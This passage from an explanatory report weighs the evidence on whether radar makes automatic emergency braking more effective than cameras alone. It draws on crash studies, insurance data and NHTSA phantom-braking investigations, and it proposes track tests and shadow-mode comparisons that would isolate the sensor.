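Even this study is too small to show whether radar helps in fog. If 1 percent of the crashes happened in fog, the sample would contain about 20 rear-end crashes of radar cars and 50 of camera cars. Radar cars would need a crash rate nearly 50 percent lower than that of camera cars for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

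Pedestrian crashes are even scarcer. The 2013–2020 study estimated that GM's pedestrian braking reduced them by 23 percent, but only 79 of the cars in these crashes had the system. UMTRI (2026), a study of 2020–2024 models, reports a 35 percent reduction in pedestrian crashes with injuries and a 57 percent reduction in rear-end injury crashes. It matched about 12 million vehicles with over 700,000 crashes but does not separate the results by sensor type.

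Estimates for pedestrian AEB range from 9 percent to 35 percent, partly because the researchers counted different crashes. The 2013–2020 GM study left out roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, where Cicchino found no benefit. PARTS included those roads, and also counted cyclists and people on scooters, whom some systems were not built to detect. If two makers' results come from different studies, the difference between them may reflect the study methods rather than the sensors.

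### Insurance claims and changes of sensor

The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of IIHS, found in 2018 that Subaru's EyeSight with pedestrian detection cut likely pedestrian insurance claims by 35 percent compared with the same models without it (IIHS, 2019). This is good evidence that two cameras can prevent pedestrian crashes without a forward radar. It doesn't show whether adding a radar would have prevented more, or whether one camera would have done as well.

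Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing the crashes of cars built just before and just after a manufacturer removed the radar from a model that otherwise stayed the same. Honda's switch to a single camera on the Civic doesn't suit this comparison well, because too much else about the car changed at the same time.

Tesla's removal of radar in 2021 provides only limited evidence about the value of radar, even though the company made the change in the middle of a model's production. Tesla keeps updating the software of cars it has already sold, and it later turned off the radar in older cars too. Researchers would therefore have to use crashes from the short period when only the older cars were using radar, and they would be comparing mature radar software with the first version of its replacement. The comparison also wouldn't test a single camera, because Tesla's cars have several.

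### What the US investigations can show

NHTSA has closed its investigation of unexpected braking in Teslas, but its investigation of their crashes in glare, fog and dust remains open. In March 2026 the agency raised the open investigation to an engineering analysis, which typically comes before a recall, and widened it to about 3.2 million cars, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

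There have also been investigations of cars with radar, including the three into Ford's BlueCruise. Radar does not rule out phantom braking. In February 2022, the same month it opened the Tesla braking case, NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in about 1.7 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords that had both a radar and a camera. It upgraded that case to an engineering analysis in April 2024 and widened it to about 3 million cars.

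Ranking these cars by number of complaints would be wrong, because a fair comparison needs the number of events divided by the distance driven, and complaints provide neither figure. In the Tesla braking case, NHTSA had 1,182 complaints from drivers, while Tesla's own records contained 25,731 reports, about 22 times as many. A manufacturer that collects less data from its cars would appear to have a smaller problem.

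Publicity also changes how many drivers complain. Techyes' *Tesla phantom braking nhtsa complaints investigation*, citing *The Washington Post*, says that NHTSA received 34 complaints in 22 months and then at least 107 in the three months to January 2022. The total was 354 when the agency opened its investigation in mid-February. If these counts are comparable, more than half of the complaints arrived within about two weeks. The cars can't have become that much worse in that time, so many drivers were probably reporting earlier events.

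Basenor's *NHTSA Closes 2022 Tesla Phantom Braking Probe*, a blog post by a company that sells car accessories, names the loss of radar as a likely cause of the braking and credits Tesla's software updates with the later fall in complaints. Both explanations are plausible, but if software largely fixed the problem without bringing radar back, the missing radar was at most part of the cause. Complaints may also have fallen because some drivers got used to the braking or used cruise control less.

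The records show no crashes in about 25,900 braking incidents. If the records are complete, the chance of a crash in any one incident is probably below one in 8,600. This figure doesn't show how often the braking occurs per kilometre.

A closed investigation does not prove that a car is safe. Electrek reported that when NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Smart Summon parking feature, the agency said the closure did not rule out a safety defect.

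### What else differs between the cars

The effect of model year can be mistaken for the effect of a sensor. In the PARTS data, AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 46 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. That six-point improvement is slightly larger than the five-point gap between radar and camera in the earlier GM study. If the cars with radar in a sample are a few years newer, researchers can easily credit the radar for improvements in software.

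A vehicle's weight and brakes also affect how well AEB works. PARTS found that AEB was about 4 percent more effective for each 1,000-pound (450 kg) reduction in vehicle weight. A heavy pickup may detect a stopped van as early as a small car does but still hit it because the pickup takes longer to stop.

The effects of **price and driver** are harder to separate from the effect of the sensors. Manufacturers often put extra sensors on expensive versions, whose buyers may be older or drive on different roads. PARTS found the systems less effective for older drivers, men and fleet vehicles. Police reports do not show whether the driver had switched AEB off, which drivers are more likely to do if it often brakes needlessly.

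Researchers measure exposure using crashes that themselves change over time. Among GM cars with no forward warning or braking, the adjusted odds that a rear-end crash involved the GM car hitting the vehicle ahead were 63 percent higher in 2021 than in 2012. Leslie and colleagues think this is probably because more of the other cars now have AEB, so fewer of them hit GM cars from behind. If that protected radar cars and camera cars equally, the comparison between them would still be fair.

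### A comparison that would isolate the sensor

On a test track, engineers could run every scenario twice in the same car, once with software that uses both camera and radar and once with software that uses only the camera. They would need to develop the camera-only version with equal care rather than just unplug the radar, because software that expects two sensors may work badly with one. They would also need to set both versions to the same rate of false alarms. Otherwise the more sensitive version would look better because it brakes more readily. The runs should include unlit roads, low sun, rain, fog and hills, where the sensors are likely to differ most.

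To compare the sensors in real traffic, a manufacturer could build one model with and without radar and assign the two versions to buyers at random. Researchers would need about 1,900 rear-end crashes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10 percent difference. The PARTS data had roughly one such crash for every 170 vehicles, and AEB halves that rate, so each group would need roughly half a million cars. No manufacturer is likely to run that experiment, but a large one could come close by changing the sensor partway through a model year and keeping everything else the same.

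A cheaper method is to sell every car with both a camera and radar, and have a second program calculate, without controlling the brakes, what the car would have done with the camera alone. The driver, road, weather and headlights are identical for both programs. Engineers would examine only the moments when the two disagreed and judge which was right. Hazards that both programs missed would not show up in this comparison, but they don't affect the difference between the two, which is all a manufacturer needs to know to decide whether to pay for the radar.
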